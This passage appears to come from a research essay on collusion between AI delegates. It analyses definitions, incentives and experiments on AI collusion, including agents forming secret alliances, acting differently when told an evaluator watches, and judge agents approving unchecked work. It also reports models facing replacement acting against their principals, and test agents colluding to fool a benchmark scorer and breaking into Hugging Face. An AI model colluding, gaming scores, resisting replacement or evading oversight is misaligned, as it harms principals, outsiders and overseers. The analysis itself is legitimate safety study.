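| Communication and harmful action (Rose and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they communicated |
| Unwanted cooperation (Hammond and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if closing a deal counts as cooperating | Yes, if closing a deal counts as cooperating | Yes |
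| Secret agreement | Yes | No | No | Only if they hide it |

Surprisingly, the commissions count as collusion under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, even though neither delegate cares what the other earns. Each delegate gains 4 and each principal loses at least 5, so the inequalities hold. The strong version of the definition does not exclude this case either. Suppose each delegate can sign or refuse, and the sale needs both signatures. If both sign, a delegate that switches to refusing loses its 4. If both refuse, a delegate that switches to signing changes nothing, because the other signature is still missing. Both signing and both refusing are therefore Nash equilibria, so delegates on separate commissions are strongly collusive.

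### Whose utility?

Whether the two copies of one model collude under this definition depends on their utility, which the sale itself does not reveal. If each delegate's utility is its principal's payoff, both are 5 worse off than if they had refused, so neither is a colluder. If the delegates are indifferent, they are not colluders either, because their utility does not change and the definition requires it to rise. But if each leans slightly toward closing the sale, and that leaning counts as utility, both gain, and even a gain of 0.001 satisfies the inequality.

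Whether a shared bias toward agreement counts as collusion thus depends on whether we count closing a deal as a gain for the delegates. Inferring their utility from their behaviour, as economists often do, would make the definition far too easy to satisfy. A delegate that closes would be assumed to prefer closing, so any two delegates that freely sign a deal would count as having gained from it, and every deal that harmed a principal would be collusive.

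Rose and colleagues go further and say that requiring utilities brings back the intention that Foxabbott and colleagues meant to drop. That seems too strong. Liar's Bar awards points whether or not the models care about them, so a score can serve as utility without implying anything about what a model intends. But a negotiation has no such neutral score for the delegate. The obvious candidate is the principal's payoff, which the instructions usually tell the delegate to pursue. By that measure, two delegates that both close at a loss can never count as colluding, even if they agreed to do so.

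Models do not always act on the objective in their instructions, either. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, all eight open-weight models accepted or refused the secret tools as they had before. DeepSeek-R1 did change, accepting the private channel 68% of the time instead of always, so the assigned goal explains part of its behaviour.

Whether the inequalities hold also depends on the outcome used for comparison. In the sale that creates value, the buyer's other supplier asks 90 and the seller's other customer offers 70. Compared with no deal, the buyer and seller each gain 10 from a sale at 80, and the other supplier loses a sale at 90. The buyer and seller have therefore colluded against the other supplier in the weak sense, though most people would call this competition. The definition needs an outside standard for which harms are illegitimate.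 Rose and colleagues leave that standard to the operator, and Hammond and colleagues introduce it with the word "unwanted".

Another option is to ignore the delegates' utility and measure only how badly their principals have done. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing AI agents that share a task, does something similar. It uses tasks with a known best outcome, such as assigning jobs within a software team, and calculates regret, the shortfall from that outcome. It also has AI judges read the agents' messages. In the sale at 80, the best outcome for the principals is no deal, so the regret is 10. It is 10 whether the delegates took a bribe, earned commissions or leaned toward agreement, so regret can show that a deal was bad but not why.

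### When ordinary offers count as communication

Rose and colleagues define collusion without reference to utility, but their communication condition is met in every negotiation, because delegates have to send each other offers. Whether delegates count as colluding then depends only on whether they take a harmful action. Two delegates that settle at 80 because they misjudge their principals' alternatives would meet the definition, at least if their principals regard such a deal as harmful.

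Adding back the causal condition does not fix this. The buyer's delegate could not have accepted 80 if the seller's delegate had not offered it, so the offer caused the harmful action. By the same reasoning, a delegate that accepted a bad price from a stranger would count as colluding.

The problem arises less in the setting Rose and colleagues built their definition for. In their main experiments, four language models sit on a committee that chooses between two options. In some runs, two of them first get a private channel and instructions to steer the vote toward a particular option, and in the control runs none do. An honest committee member has little reason to cast the harmful vote, and only the colluders have exchanged private messages. A negotiation lacks these contrasts, since both delegates take part in every exchange and an honest delegate can easily make a bad deal.

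*Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* defines collusion as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role because of interaction with other agents, which requires neither a gain nor an intention. This definition has a similar weakness. Suppose a hard-bargaining seller's delegate wears down the buyer's delegate until it pays more than its limit. The definition counts this as collusion because the interaction made the buyer's delegate leave its role, even though the seller's delegate did its job.

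### The definition from here on

A narrower causal condition avoids these problems. From here on, two delegates collude if together they harm a principal or an outsider, and at least one would have acted differently toward a stranger who made the same offers and sent nothing else. The difference may come from a payment, a promise, a common goal or concern for the other delegate. Collusion requires neither secrecy nor personal gain. When the harm falls on an outsider and there are no offers to hold constant, the test is whether each agent would have acted the same way without the others.

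A bribe counts as collusion, because the buyer's delegate would have refused a plain offer of 80. Tacit price-fixing counts too, because each seller would cut its price if the other did not retaliate. Two delegates on commission do not collude, and neither do two copies of a model that would each have accepted 80 from anyone. The copies share a bias. Hammond and colleagues note in passing that the decisions of two AI agents can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication.

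The definition needs an exception for deception. If the seller's delegate tricks the buyer's delegate into thinking that 80 is a good price, the buyer's delegate behaves differently than it would have with a stranger, but it is not colluding. A delegate colludes only if it had the information that the terms were bad for its principal and was not deceived about them. This condition brings back a little of what "intention" was meant to capture, but only a little, because a principal who told the delegate about the supplier at 75 can check the instructions without speculating about the delegate's motives.

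The main reason for choosing this definition is that it leaves the question open. If collusion required a gain, a delegate with nothing at stake would by definition be unable to collude, and no experiment would be needed. If any harmful deal counted, a shared bias would be a form of collusion, and the two explanations of the sale at 80 would no longer be alternatives.

Whether colluders gain still matters when choosing a remedy. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) includes sanctions and leniency for whistleblowers among the mechanisms that people have developed against collusion. Both work by changing what a colluder stands to gain or lose, so they would have no effect on a delegate with nothing at stake, and neither would a reward for honesty.

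## What an AI delegate could have at stake

Not everyone accepts that an AI delegate has nothing to gain or lose. Some economists model AI agents as though they maximised money, and some AI researchers think that models act to keep themselves running. If either group is right, a seller could find something to offer a buyer's AI delegate.

The trade-offs a delegate makes are better evidence of what it values than its own answers, which can be false. Zeng and Rudzicz found that a model could deny having accepted a tool it still had.

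### A behavioural test

A delegate has a stake in something if it accepts worse terms for its principal in return for more of that thing. Take the buyer who can get the good elsewhere for 75, and suppose his delegate knows this. The seller's delegate asks a price *p* and offers *x* units of something else on top, which might be points in a scoring system, a favourable review or a promise of later business. If the buyer's delegate accepts, the buyer loses *p* − 75. A simple model of the delegate is that it accepts whenever

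*p* − 75 ≤ *rx* + ε.

Here ε is the delegate's leaning toward closing deals, and *r* is how much of the buyer's money it gives up for one unit of the extra thing. If *r* is zero, the delegate has no stake in that thing.

A tester can measure both ε and *r* by raising *x* and keeping the rest of the negotiation the same. Suppose one delegate accepts prices up to 76 when *x* is 0 and up to 80 when *x* is 2. Its ε is 1 and its *r* is 2. If another delegate accepts prices up to 80 whatever *x* is, its ε is 5 and its *r* is 0. Both would close at 80 when *x* is 2, but only the second would do so when *x* is 0.

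The extra thing offered to the delegate must be useless to the buyer, since otherwise accepting the deal may serve the buyer well. The delegate must also get it only by accepting the deal. A friendly message that softens the delegate whether or not it signs is persuasion rather than a reward for signing. The offer should not look like an instruction from the delegate's own side, because a model that collects points when told to may only be obeying.

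*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes a related measure for personal agents that work for one user over months. The *incentive elasticity* of a lever, such as a bonus or a budget for thinking, is the percentage change in the user's return divided by the percentage change in the lever, with other levers fixed. The return is the value of the completed tasks divided by their cost. Su calls an agent incentive-responsive if any lever has a nonzero elasticity.

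That is too generous here, because some levers change what an agent can do. In a simulation, Su cut an agent's authority from about 3.6 to 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the return fell by 74.6%. But the agent could no longer complete tasks that needed more permission, so the drop does not show that it would trade anything for authority. Changes to its bonus and base pay made no detectable difference, but Su had written the rules for how the simulated agent responded to pay, so this result is weak evidence about language models.

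Su also tested real models. A DeepSeek model attempted 60 tasks with answers that a program could check, such as finding a free slot in several calendars, first with a plain prompt and then with one saying that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. It solved 54 tasks with the plain prompt and 52 with the prompt about its bonus and job, a difference well within chance (p = 0.62). When Su instead sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with more room to think, and allowed one retry after a failure, all 60 tasks were solved. This setup cost 4.8 times as much and improved the results by adding ability, so it provides no evidence about motive.

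The null result is weak support for the view that models have no use for a bonus. Three of the four kinds of task were already at 100%, so a bonus could only have helped on the 15 scheduling tasks. Nobody paid the bonus either. As Su puts it, "we cannot pay a language model". More importantly, the prompt promised a reward for doing what the user wanted, so the model never had to choose between the reward and the user. A delegate that doesn't work harder for a promised bonus might still betray its principal for something else.

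### Treating the agent as a money maximiser

*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) suggests modelling an AI agent as if its utility were the user's payment minus the cost of the work. Most providers charge either by the token (the fragment of text that a model reads or writes) or by subscription. An agent that maximised money would be wordy if paid by the token and would settle for lower quality if paid by subscription. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen would replace both schemes with contracts that pay for results.

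In an experiment by Saig and colleagues (2026), a service sends each request to one of three OpenAI models, and the user cannot see which. Under the contract that best induces the service to use the strongest model, GPT-4o, the user pays $0.03 for a long answer without checking it. The user checks a short answer against the output of another advanced model and pays $0.47 if it compares well. This leaves the user 14% better off than the best simpler contract.

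The party that responds to such a contract is whoever chooses the model and pays for the computing, normally a company. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that their assumption rests partly on conflating agents with their providers. They defend it by arguing that a provider may design its agents to serve its business, or that agents may absorb the provider's goals in training. As early evidence, they cite Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose work on complex engineering tasks got worse. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes, both of which saved computing. The model began to decide how long to think, and the default level of effort was set to medium.

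The example shows that Anthropic's choices affected the agent, but people at the company made those choices. To test whether the model has a stake in the company's income, someone would have to keep the settings fixed, change what the company earns, and see whether the model behaves differently. A model that thinks less because of its default setting would presumably do so even if that setting lost Anthropic money.

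Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, avoid this confusion by making the agent a specialist that buys its computing from publicly available models. The agent picks a model *m* and a number of tokens *x*, neither of which the principal can see. It receives a share α of the value of the work and pays for the tokens, so its utility is

*U* = α·*q*ₘ(*x*) − *c*ₘ·*x*,

where *q*ₘ(*x*) is the quality that the model reaches with *x* tokens and *c*ₘ is the cost of each token. Quality rises with *x* but levels off. In the main case, a low share leads the agent to use a cheap model, and above some threshold it switches to a more expensive and more capable one.

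The same reasoning applies to a company that negotiates for buyers. Suppose a stronger model costs the company 0.50 more per negotiation and gets a price 2.45 lower, which was the stronger model's average advantage as a buyer in Anthropic's market. If the buyer pays the company a share of his savings, the company gains from using the stronger model when that share exceeds 0.50/2.45, or about 20%. Under a flat fee, the company saves 0.50 by using the weaker model, and the buyer may never notice.

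Sreenivas and Larson tested their theory with two learning algorithms as the principal and the agent, using quality curves fitted to real open-weight models. The algorithms settled close to the predicted contract. But they are designed to seek higher payoffs, so the result supports the mathematics but doesn't show that a language model would respond to a share of the proceeds.

### How a provider's interest reaches a deal

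A provider can have a stake in a deal even if the model does not. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) discusses Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from competing websites. Amazon benefits if users stay in its app and if the agent recommends its advertising partners' products. It does not tell users how the agent weighs those products against alternatives. The brief gives the hypothetical example of an AI travel agent that books a more expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones.

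A provider can instruct a model to serve its interests, but the model may follow such instructions only loosely. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reproduced four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve language models. Adding a request for a table, about thirty tokens long, to the user's prompt removed the sponsorship effect in every model, although it did not help where the sponsored product was harmful. A human agent on commission would still want the commission after a client asked for a table, which suggests that the models were weighing the provider's instructions against the user's. The comparison isn't perfect, since a table also makes it harder for a human agent to hide the cheaper option.

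The provider can also influence the result without telling the negotiating model anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this with a synthetic shopping assistant that asks users about their needs and passes the answers to a separate recommender. The platform chooses questions about attributes on which its sponsored product does well. Users answer truthfully, and the recommender, which has no information about the sponsorship, uses the answers to recommend a product that may suit them less. In the sale at 80, an assistant might ask the buyer how soon he needs the good but never ask whether he has another supplier. The delegate would then close at 80 without the information that the terms were bad, so it would not be colluding by the definition adopted earlier.

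The provider's pricing determines which outcome it favours:

| How the provider earns | What raises its profit | What it would want from the two delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token | Longer talks | Much haggling, whether or not they agree |
| Subscription | Less computing per customer | A quick end to the talks, with or without a deal |
| Fixed fee per closed deal | More deals | A sale at any price |
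| Percentage of the price | More deals and higher prices | A sale, at a high price |
| Referral fee from one seller | More sales by that seller | A sale with that seller, even if another is cheaper |

Advertising adds another conflict. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical study of a monopoly platform, points out that an AI model that understands users' needs better also matches advertisements to them better, so improving the model can make steering users more valuable.

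One provider can serve both sides, as Anthropic did in its experimental market. Suppose a provider charges each principal 1 for every closed deal, so the sale at 80 earns it 2. If the delegates refuse that sale and both principals go to alternatives outside the provider's service, it earns nothing. If it also serves the supplier who would sell at 75 and the customer who would pay 85, it earns 4 from the two better deals that follow a refusal. Closing at 80 would still earn it 2, or 4 if the leftover supplier and customer also trade with each other. The provider therefore has the strongest incentive to push the bad deal when it serves both parties but not their alternatives.

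If that provider trains or instructs its delegates to make a deal with anyone, each has an ordinary conflict of interest, like a human delegate paid on commission. If it tells them to concede more readily to each other than to outsiders, each would accept offers from the others that it would refuse from an outsider. This is collusion organised by the provider, and it doesn't require the delegates to have a stake of their own.

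Provider revenue can work as a side transfer between companies. A seller can pay the buyer's provider a referral fee. Money is worth as much to the provider as to anyone else, so a buyer who wants a collusion-proof contract must reward the provider's loyalty with at least the amount of the fee. Genasci Smith and colleagues prefer a legal duty of loyalty and disclosure of referral fees. They would place the duty on developers and deployers, observing that software cannot bear it, partly because an AI agent has no assets to pay damages. One delegate can also bring revenue to the other's provider by closing a deal that carries a fee. Whether the other delegate acts on this depends on what its provider has built into it.

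### Reward in training

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a program or a person scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more frequent. The score is usually called a *reward*, which makes it sound like a wage.

A wage motivates workers because they expect to be paid, so an employer who stops paying will sooner or later lose their effort. Training reward instead changes a model's parameters after it has acted. A delegate in use normally receives no reward, but it keeps whatever habits the training rewards produced.

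*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) shows a small version of this with prompts in place of parameters. Two agents each choose from options with visible values, one of which is secretly unsafe. Neither can find its own unsafe option, but each can pay to learn the other's and post a warning. Malenfant let Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, repeatedly revise its own instructions to raise its score. Success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the agents almost stopped paying for information. They had learned that the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one in this version of the game, so they chose the next highest.

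He then froze the instructions and changed the game. When the unsafe option no longer depended on the visible values, success fell to 12.5%. When the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, success fell to zero, although the same model with its original instructions succeeded every time. The score had shaped the rule, and the agents kept following it even when it scored nothing. A delegate trained on negotiations in which nearly every deal was good might similarly keep closing deals when its principal has a better alternative.

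Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, treat an already trained model's alignment as what economists call a hidden characteristic, like the quality of a used car, which the seller knows and the buyer does not. The usual remedy is screening, which for a model means running benchmarks and adversarial tests before the organisation adopts it. Paying for performance is the usual remedy for hidden effort, but it does little about a characteristic that is already fixed.

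One delegate cannot give another training reward, so training reward could hardly serve as a side transfer. Indirectly, a provider might train later models on records of past negotiations, and a counterpart's praise could raise a record's score. But any benefit would go to a successor model, and the current delegate would have to care about that for the praise to work as a side transfer. Praise may well soften a delegate whose training rewarded pleasing people, but as long as it doesn't depend on closing the deal, it is persuasion rather than a side transfer.

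### A score in the prompt

Instructions can give a delegate a goal that conflicts with its principal's interest. Whether models pursue such a goal is easier to test, and Malenfant did so with a second version of his game. He replaced the partner with a script, so that the team succeeded exactly when the model paid for information. The model read its own payoffs in the prompt. By declining, it kept a local reward of 0.35. By paying a cost *k* for the information, it gave up the local reward and received a share α of a team reward worth 1 in all. Paying therefore raises the model's own score only if

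α > 0.35 + *k*.

Suppose *k* is 0.10. With a share of 0.40, the model loses 0.05 by helping, while its partner gains 0.60. With a share of 0.50, the model gains 0.05 by helping.

Each model made 3,015 decisions with varying costs and shares. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own payoff almost exactly. It never paid when paying would have lost it 0.05 and always paid when paying would have gained it 0.05. The open-weight Nemotron-3 Ultra paid in 0 of 405 decisions just below the break-even point and in 404 of 405 just above it. Claude Opus 4.8 paid 14.8% of the time just below that point and always just above it, but it paid in 46.3% of all decisions where paying lowered its score.

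Fable 5, another Anthropic model, paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying lowered its score. Both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 understood the payoffs, since they answered every question about them correctly. The models' explanations sometimes acknowledged the private loss and prioritized keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. That looks more like regard for the other agent than indifference, although a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it acts as it does.

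Fable 5 behaved differently in the full game, where its partner was another model and the two had to complete every step themselves. It acquired information 55.6% of the time when this was free and never when it cost 0.40. The model thus seemed sensitive to its payoff in the full game, though it had seemed almost indifferent to it in the earlier setting. A single test of a delegate's stake may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

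These scores resemble a stake in the behavioural sense, because some models choose a smaller gain for themselves over a larger one for others. But the prompt told them what their payoffs were, so they may have taken the payoffs as instructions. Zeng and Rudzicz's results suggest that assigned goals explain only part of what models do.

A score in the prompt could still serve as a side transfer. Suppose an operator tells a buyer's delegate to maximise the buyer's savings plus 4 points for each deal it closes, and the buyer will order from the supplier at 75 if the talks fail. Closing at 80 would cost the buyer 5 and earn 4 points, so the delegate refuses. The seller's delegate then promises to sign a second contract that would otherwise fall through and that neither helps nor harms the buyer. Closing both deals earns 8 points, which outweighs the loss of 5, so the buyer's delegate accepts.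 This is collusion because it would have refused a stranger who offered 80 and nothing else.

The seller's delegate can provide this reward simply by signing. It is less certain that the buyer's delegate would act on the promise, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra followed their scores closely enough to make it plausible. Malenfant's models saw exact payoffs and had a partner that never broke its word, whereas a delegate would have to estimate the promise's value and decide whether to believe it. The operator can remove the problem by deleting the points.

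### Continued operation, memory and reputation

A human employee may value keeping the job more than any single bribe. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that language models can have a similar interest. They rely on simulations by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which models that learned they might soon be replaced acted against the people they worked for. Rauba and colleagues report that the misconduct appeared across leading models and that avoiding it required removing both the threat and any conflict of goals.

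Those simulations give some evidence about whether a threat can change behaviour, but they don't measure how much a delegate would give up in response, such as whether it would pay 80 instead of 75 in a negotiation for a better chance of staying in service. Su's prompt made a weak version of the threat by mentioning continued employment, and this had no detectable effect. But Su's models worked only on calendars and tables, and they could protect themselves only by doing the job.

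Some designers want to give agents a stake in their own future. Su proposes that personal agents earn larger budgets and more authority when they perform well and lose them when they perform badly. This works only if the agent gives enough weight to later payoffs, as with the two sellers who hold their prices at 80. According to Su, the operator can influence that weight, for example by preserving the agent's memory and keeping its account open.

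Current products mostly lack such a scheme. Su notes that in Muse, Meta's personal agent, the user sets the permissions and pays for the service tier, so the agent earns or loses nothing through its conduct. Su's simulation also gives little support to tenure, because removing it changed the return by only 0.1%. Su attributes this to the bonuses and verification, which were already strong enough to make effort worthwhile.

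A scheme like Su's could give one delegate a way to bribe another. Suppose an operator updates a delegate's reputation after each negotiation, weighting the old score 0.8 and the new result 0.2, and lets the delegate send messages unsupervised once its reputation reaches 0.7. If a delegate at 0.65 closes a deal, and the operator counts that as a result of 1, its reputation rises to 0.72. The other side's delegate can therefore help it gain permission to send messages unsupervised by agreeing to a deal. Su's design guards against this by scoring verified success, cost and other measures together, but that safeguard would be lost if an operator counted only closed deals. Su also warns that an agent with something to lose from termination may learn to protect itself.

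Good ratings from the other side could also reward a delegate, but on a marketplace the rating usually goes to the principal's account. When Muse mishandled Matt Robb's keyboard sale, for example, Robb got the negative rating. A delegate that accepted a worse price in return for a good rating might therefore be serving its principal, if the rating was worth the difference in price.

No test described here has offered a delegate memory in exchange for worse terms, but a delegate without memory cannot claim what it was promised or punish a broken promise. Memory can also keep earlier collusion going. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studies agents that judge each other's work and sometimes accept it without the test log they are supposed to see. In an exploratory experiment with one model, GPT-6-Luna, agents with a saved history of colluding accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work, while agents of the same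 build accepted 5 of 60 after the experimenters wiped their memory. When nothing from the partner could reach them, the agents with a colluding history accepted only 4 of 60, so they had not simply become willing to approve anything.

In the same experiments, agents bid points for a complete log. Those with a colluding history bid 7.2 on average, against 10.8 for agents with no memory. Agents whose history stopped before they had colluded bid only 6.8, so the lower bids come from the earlier play for rewards and are not evidence that colluding made agents less interested in doing the job properly.

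A delegate cannot keep its counterpart running, and it can restore or erase the counterpart's memory only with access to the system that stores that memory. But it can help the counterpart meet the standard the operator uses to decide which delegates to keep. If the operator judges delegates by closed deals, any counterpart can help in this way by agreeing to a deal. If the operator wipes a delegate's memory after each sale, promises between delegates become hard to keep, though the delegate also forgets what it has learned about its principal.

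## Collusion without side payments: shared goals and regard for the other agent

Agents who already want the same thing don't need side payments to help each other. In Tirole's workshop, the worker bribes the engineer because the worker wants the faults hidden, while the engineer would rather collect the reward for reporting them. The argument that delegates with no personal stake cannot collude is that neither can bribe the other if nothing it can offer is worth anything to the other. This assumes that the delegates want different things, as the worker and the engineer do.

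Suppose two agents gain *a* and *b*, each by its own measure, from a joint plan against their principals. If they can pay each other without loss, the plan is worth carrying out whenever *a* + *b* is positive, because the agent who gains can compensate the one who loses. If they cannot pay each other, *a* and *b* must both be positive. If the worker has 20 at stake and the engineer would give up a reward of 10, *a* is 20 and *b* is −10, so the plan depends on a bribe. If the engineer also values a clean report at 12, perhaps out of pride in the workshop, *b* is 2 and he hides the faults without a bribe.

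The principal's reward has to outweigh this liking as well as any bribe. If a clean report is worth *c* to the engineer, the condition for a collusion-proof contract becomes

s ≥ kD + *c*.

If a bribe is useless to him, *k* is zero, but the reward must still be at least *c*. An AI delegate that has no use for a bribe probably has no use for a reward either, so its principal may have no way to offset *c*.

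Two AI delegates could collude without side payments in at least three ways. They may share a goal that conflicts with their principals' interests. One may give weight to what the other wants. Or they may be copies of one model, each expecting the other to choose as it does.

### A common goal

Suppose a marketplace instructs its delegates to close as many deals as possible between its own users. Each delegate values a closed deal at 8 and counts its own principal's loss in full. In the sale at 80, each principal loses 5, so each delegate gains 3 and signs. If only the seller's delegate had this goal, even a bribe would not secure the deal, because the seller's delegate could offer at most 3 and the buyer's delegate would need 5.

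A delegate that would accept 80 from anyone has an agreement bias and is not colluding. These two collude under the definition adopted earlier, because they would refuse 80 from a trader outside the marketplace, where a sale does not count toward their goal. A common goal could also lead delegates to cover for each other. The buyer's delegate could omit the supplier at 75 from its report, and the seller's delegate could confirm that 80 was the going rate.

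Agents with a common goal still have to coordinate, and *Colosseum* tested how well language models do so. In its software task, agents running on the same model discuss who should take which job, then each pick one. The team's score rises with the number and importance of the jobs done, and falls with the effort spent and whenever two agents pick the same job. The experimenters opened a private channel between two agents chosen at random. In some runs they also gave the pair a common goal by telling it that it was a secret coalition and must maximise its joint reward. In other runs the pair got the channel with no new instructions. Any harm fell on the teammates and, through the team's score, on whoever had set the task, in effect the principal.

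The experimenters measured collusion in actions and in messages. For actions, they compared how far the pair and its teammates each fell short of the best choices open to them, and called the difference the coalition's advantage. An AI judge scored the messages from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5.

With the planted goal, the pair's advantage rose in 15 of 19 models, and the judge's score rose by at least a point in 15 of 19. With the channel alone, the advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, about what chance would produce. Averaged over the models, the channel alone raised the judge's score by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised the advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could well be zero.

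The rise in the judge's score is weak evidence of collusion. A score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so ordinary planning in private could account for half a point. In one run without the planted goal, an agent told its partner which job it was taking and suggested that they avoid duplicates, as a good colleague would. The experiment also could not separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk.

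One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did better for itself with the channel alone. Its advantage rose by 2.18 over 50 paired runs (interval 0.07 to 4.30). The experimenters call this result exploratory because they chose the model for the larger test after it had already shown a big effect.

Some agents also planned to collude and then didn't, which *Colosseum* calls "collusion on paper". Pairs of Kimi-K2 agents gained little even when the experimenters let them choose first, although better jobs were available. In other runs, colluders who tried to persuade their teammates ended up going for the same job, because it suited both of them best. Their shortfall grew to as much as 2.77 times its size without the persuasion. Colluding agents therefore need a way to divide the work as well as a reason to cooperate.

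In a simulated hospital, experimenters told some pairs of agents to lower the whole system's performance regardless of their own results, and the pairs complied without any reward. When a pair included the agent in charge of shared supplies, the hospital's shortfall, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose to between 0.16 and 0.30, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 when the pair sought its own reward. Pairs without that agent usually did less damage. So agents can collude without profiting, at least when someone gives them the goal, but they need control over something that matters.

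Two delegates in a negotiation have that control, since a sale needs only their signatures, and they have no jobs to divide. The coordination failures in *Colosseum* therefore give little reassurance to a buyer and a seller whose delegates share a goal.

### Alliances between rivals

The agents in *Colosseum* belonged to one team, whereas Zeng and Rudzicz offered alliances to competing agents. Their experiment is sometimes closer to bribery than it first appears. An agent that accepted the openly unfair tool then chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Besides the private channel, they offered a secret hint, which in the bluffing game was that partners should not challenge each other.

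The partners then promised not to challenge each other, and they revealed their cards in 79.6% of 1,869 private messages. Each gave up its chance to catch the other's bluffs in return for the same favour. This payment in kind let both score more at the expense of the other two players. Those two were outsiders in the sense used here, since no colluder was playing on anyone else's behalf. The experimenters supplied the points and the opportunity to collude, but the models chose whether to take it.

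The pursuit of points does not fully explain the results, since the open-weight models answered the same way without the instruction to maximise their score. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 still accepted the channel every time, but its acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%. In a separate sample of 20 offers without the instruction, it refused 18 and mentioned fairness in every refusal. The assigned goal seems to have suppressed an objection that GPT-4.1 could otherwise act on.

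An alliance also fails if one side refuses. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to share the hint in 97% and 95% of their accepted offers. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% and 5% of their alliances took effect. A delegate that reliably refuses therefore protects its principal from this kind of pact, even if the other delegate proposes one. Claude's refusal was not fully reliable, because it accepted the hint in 49% of offers when the description was neutral instead of openly unfair.

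Mentioning an observer can also change whether a model accepts an offer to collude. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, accepted the openly unfair channel every time when the offer did not mention an observer. Its acceptance fell to 20% when Zeng and Rudzicz told it that an outside evaluator could inspect its decision, and to 64% when they told it that the evaluator could not. These rates are rough because results varied widely between wordings of the same offer, but they still make it risky to infer from a monitored test how a delegate will behave unmonitored.

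### Regard for the other delegate

A delegate with no wish of its own to close a deal might close it because the other delegate wants to. Regard here means only that a delegate gives weight to what another agent wants when making choices, whatever the reason it does so. Tirole counted affection among the things that can replace money, and this kind of regard requires no favour in return.

In the sale at 80, suppose the seller's delegate wants a deal, perhaps because its operator keeps only the delegates that close. Its wish is worth 8, on the same scale as the principals' losses. It signs, since 8 is more than its own principal's loss of 5. The buyer's delegate gains nothing by closing. It counts the buyer's loss of 5 in full, and it counts the other delegate's wish with a weight *w*. It therefore signs when

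8*w* > 5,

or when *w* is above 0.625. At a weight of 0.5 it refuses, because 4 is less than 5. At 0.7 it signs, because 5.6 is more than 5.

A weight of 0.625 is high, since the buyer's delegate must care about the other's wish almost two thirds as much as about the buyer's money. But a lower weight is enough if the delegates can change the price. At a price *p* between 75 and 85, the buyer's delegate signs if 8*w* > *p* − 75, and the seller's delegate signs if 8 > 85 − *p*, so at any price above 77. Both will sign at some price if 75 + 8*w* > 77, so *w* only has to exceed 0.25. With a weight of 0.5, they could settle at 78. The buyer then loses 3, less than the 4 at which his delegate values the wish, and the seller loses 7, less than the 8 at which her delegate values it. The principals still lose 10 between them.

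Looking for a payment won't help the buyer, because the seller's delegate gives his delegate nothing. He could instead limit what the delegates tell each other. If they exchange only prices, his delegate may not learn how badly the other wants a deal, and would then have less reason to favor the other out of regard for it.

The buyer's delegate isn't colluding if it has the same regard for every counterpart that seems eager to close. It would accept 80 from an equally eager stranger, and a regard of 0.7 then has the same effect as an agreement bias of 5.6. Developers train models to be considerate, so this general regard may well be more common than loyalty to a particular agent. Two considerate delegates can even close a sale that neither wants, if each wrongly supposes that the other wants it.

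Malenfant's experiments allow a rough estimate of the weight a model puts on its partner's gain. When helping reduced a model's payoff by 0.05 and raised its partner's by 0.60, a model that cared only about the payoffs would help if that weight was above 0.05/0.60, or about 0.083. Fable 5 nearly always helped, so its weight was probably higher, while GPT-5.6 Sol never helped at that loss, so its weight was probably lower.

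Even if Fable 5's behaviour came from regard for the other agent, a weight above 0.083 does not show that the weight would reach 0.625. Helping in that game also raised the team's total, so it left nobody's principal worse off. The payoffs came from the experimenter's prompt. An experiment on the sale at 80 would have to set the partner's interest directly against the principal's.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

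In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had given them a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks and intended each to work alone. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with each other and about 700 of them joined the attack.

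The agents shared a goal before they made contact. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way because of an unintended flaw in the benchmark. These agents wanted a passing score anyway and looked for ways to cheat. Once in contact, they worked together to find a general method of fooling the automatic scorer, and the attack grew out of that work. Wijk and colleagues think the attack's main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that this was the most common motive in the agents' own reasoning, followed by finding answers to particular tasks and obtaining shared tools or access. He adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

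The attack harmed an outsider, Hugging Face, and the agents' principal, OpenAI. OpenAI got a corrupted evaluation, and the agents also compromised its infrastructure. Nobody gave the agents the goal of cheating. OpenAI set the tasks, but it told the agents that any method other than the specified one would fail. It also did not invite them to cooperate.

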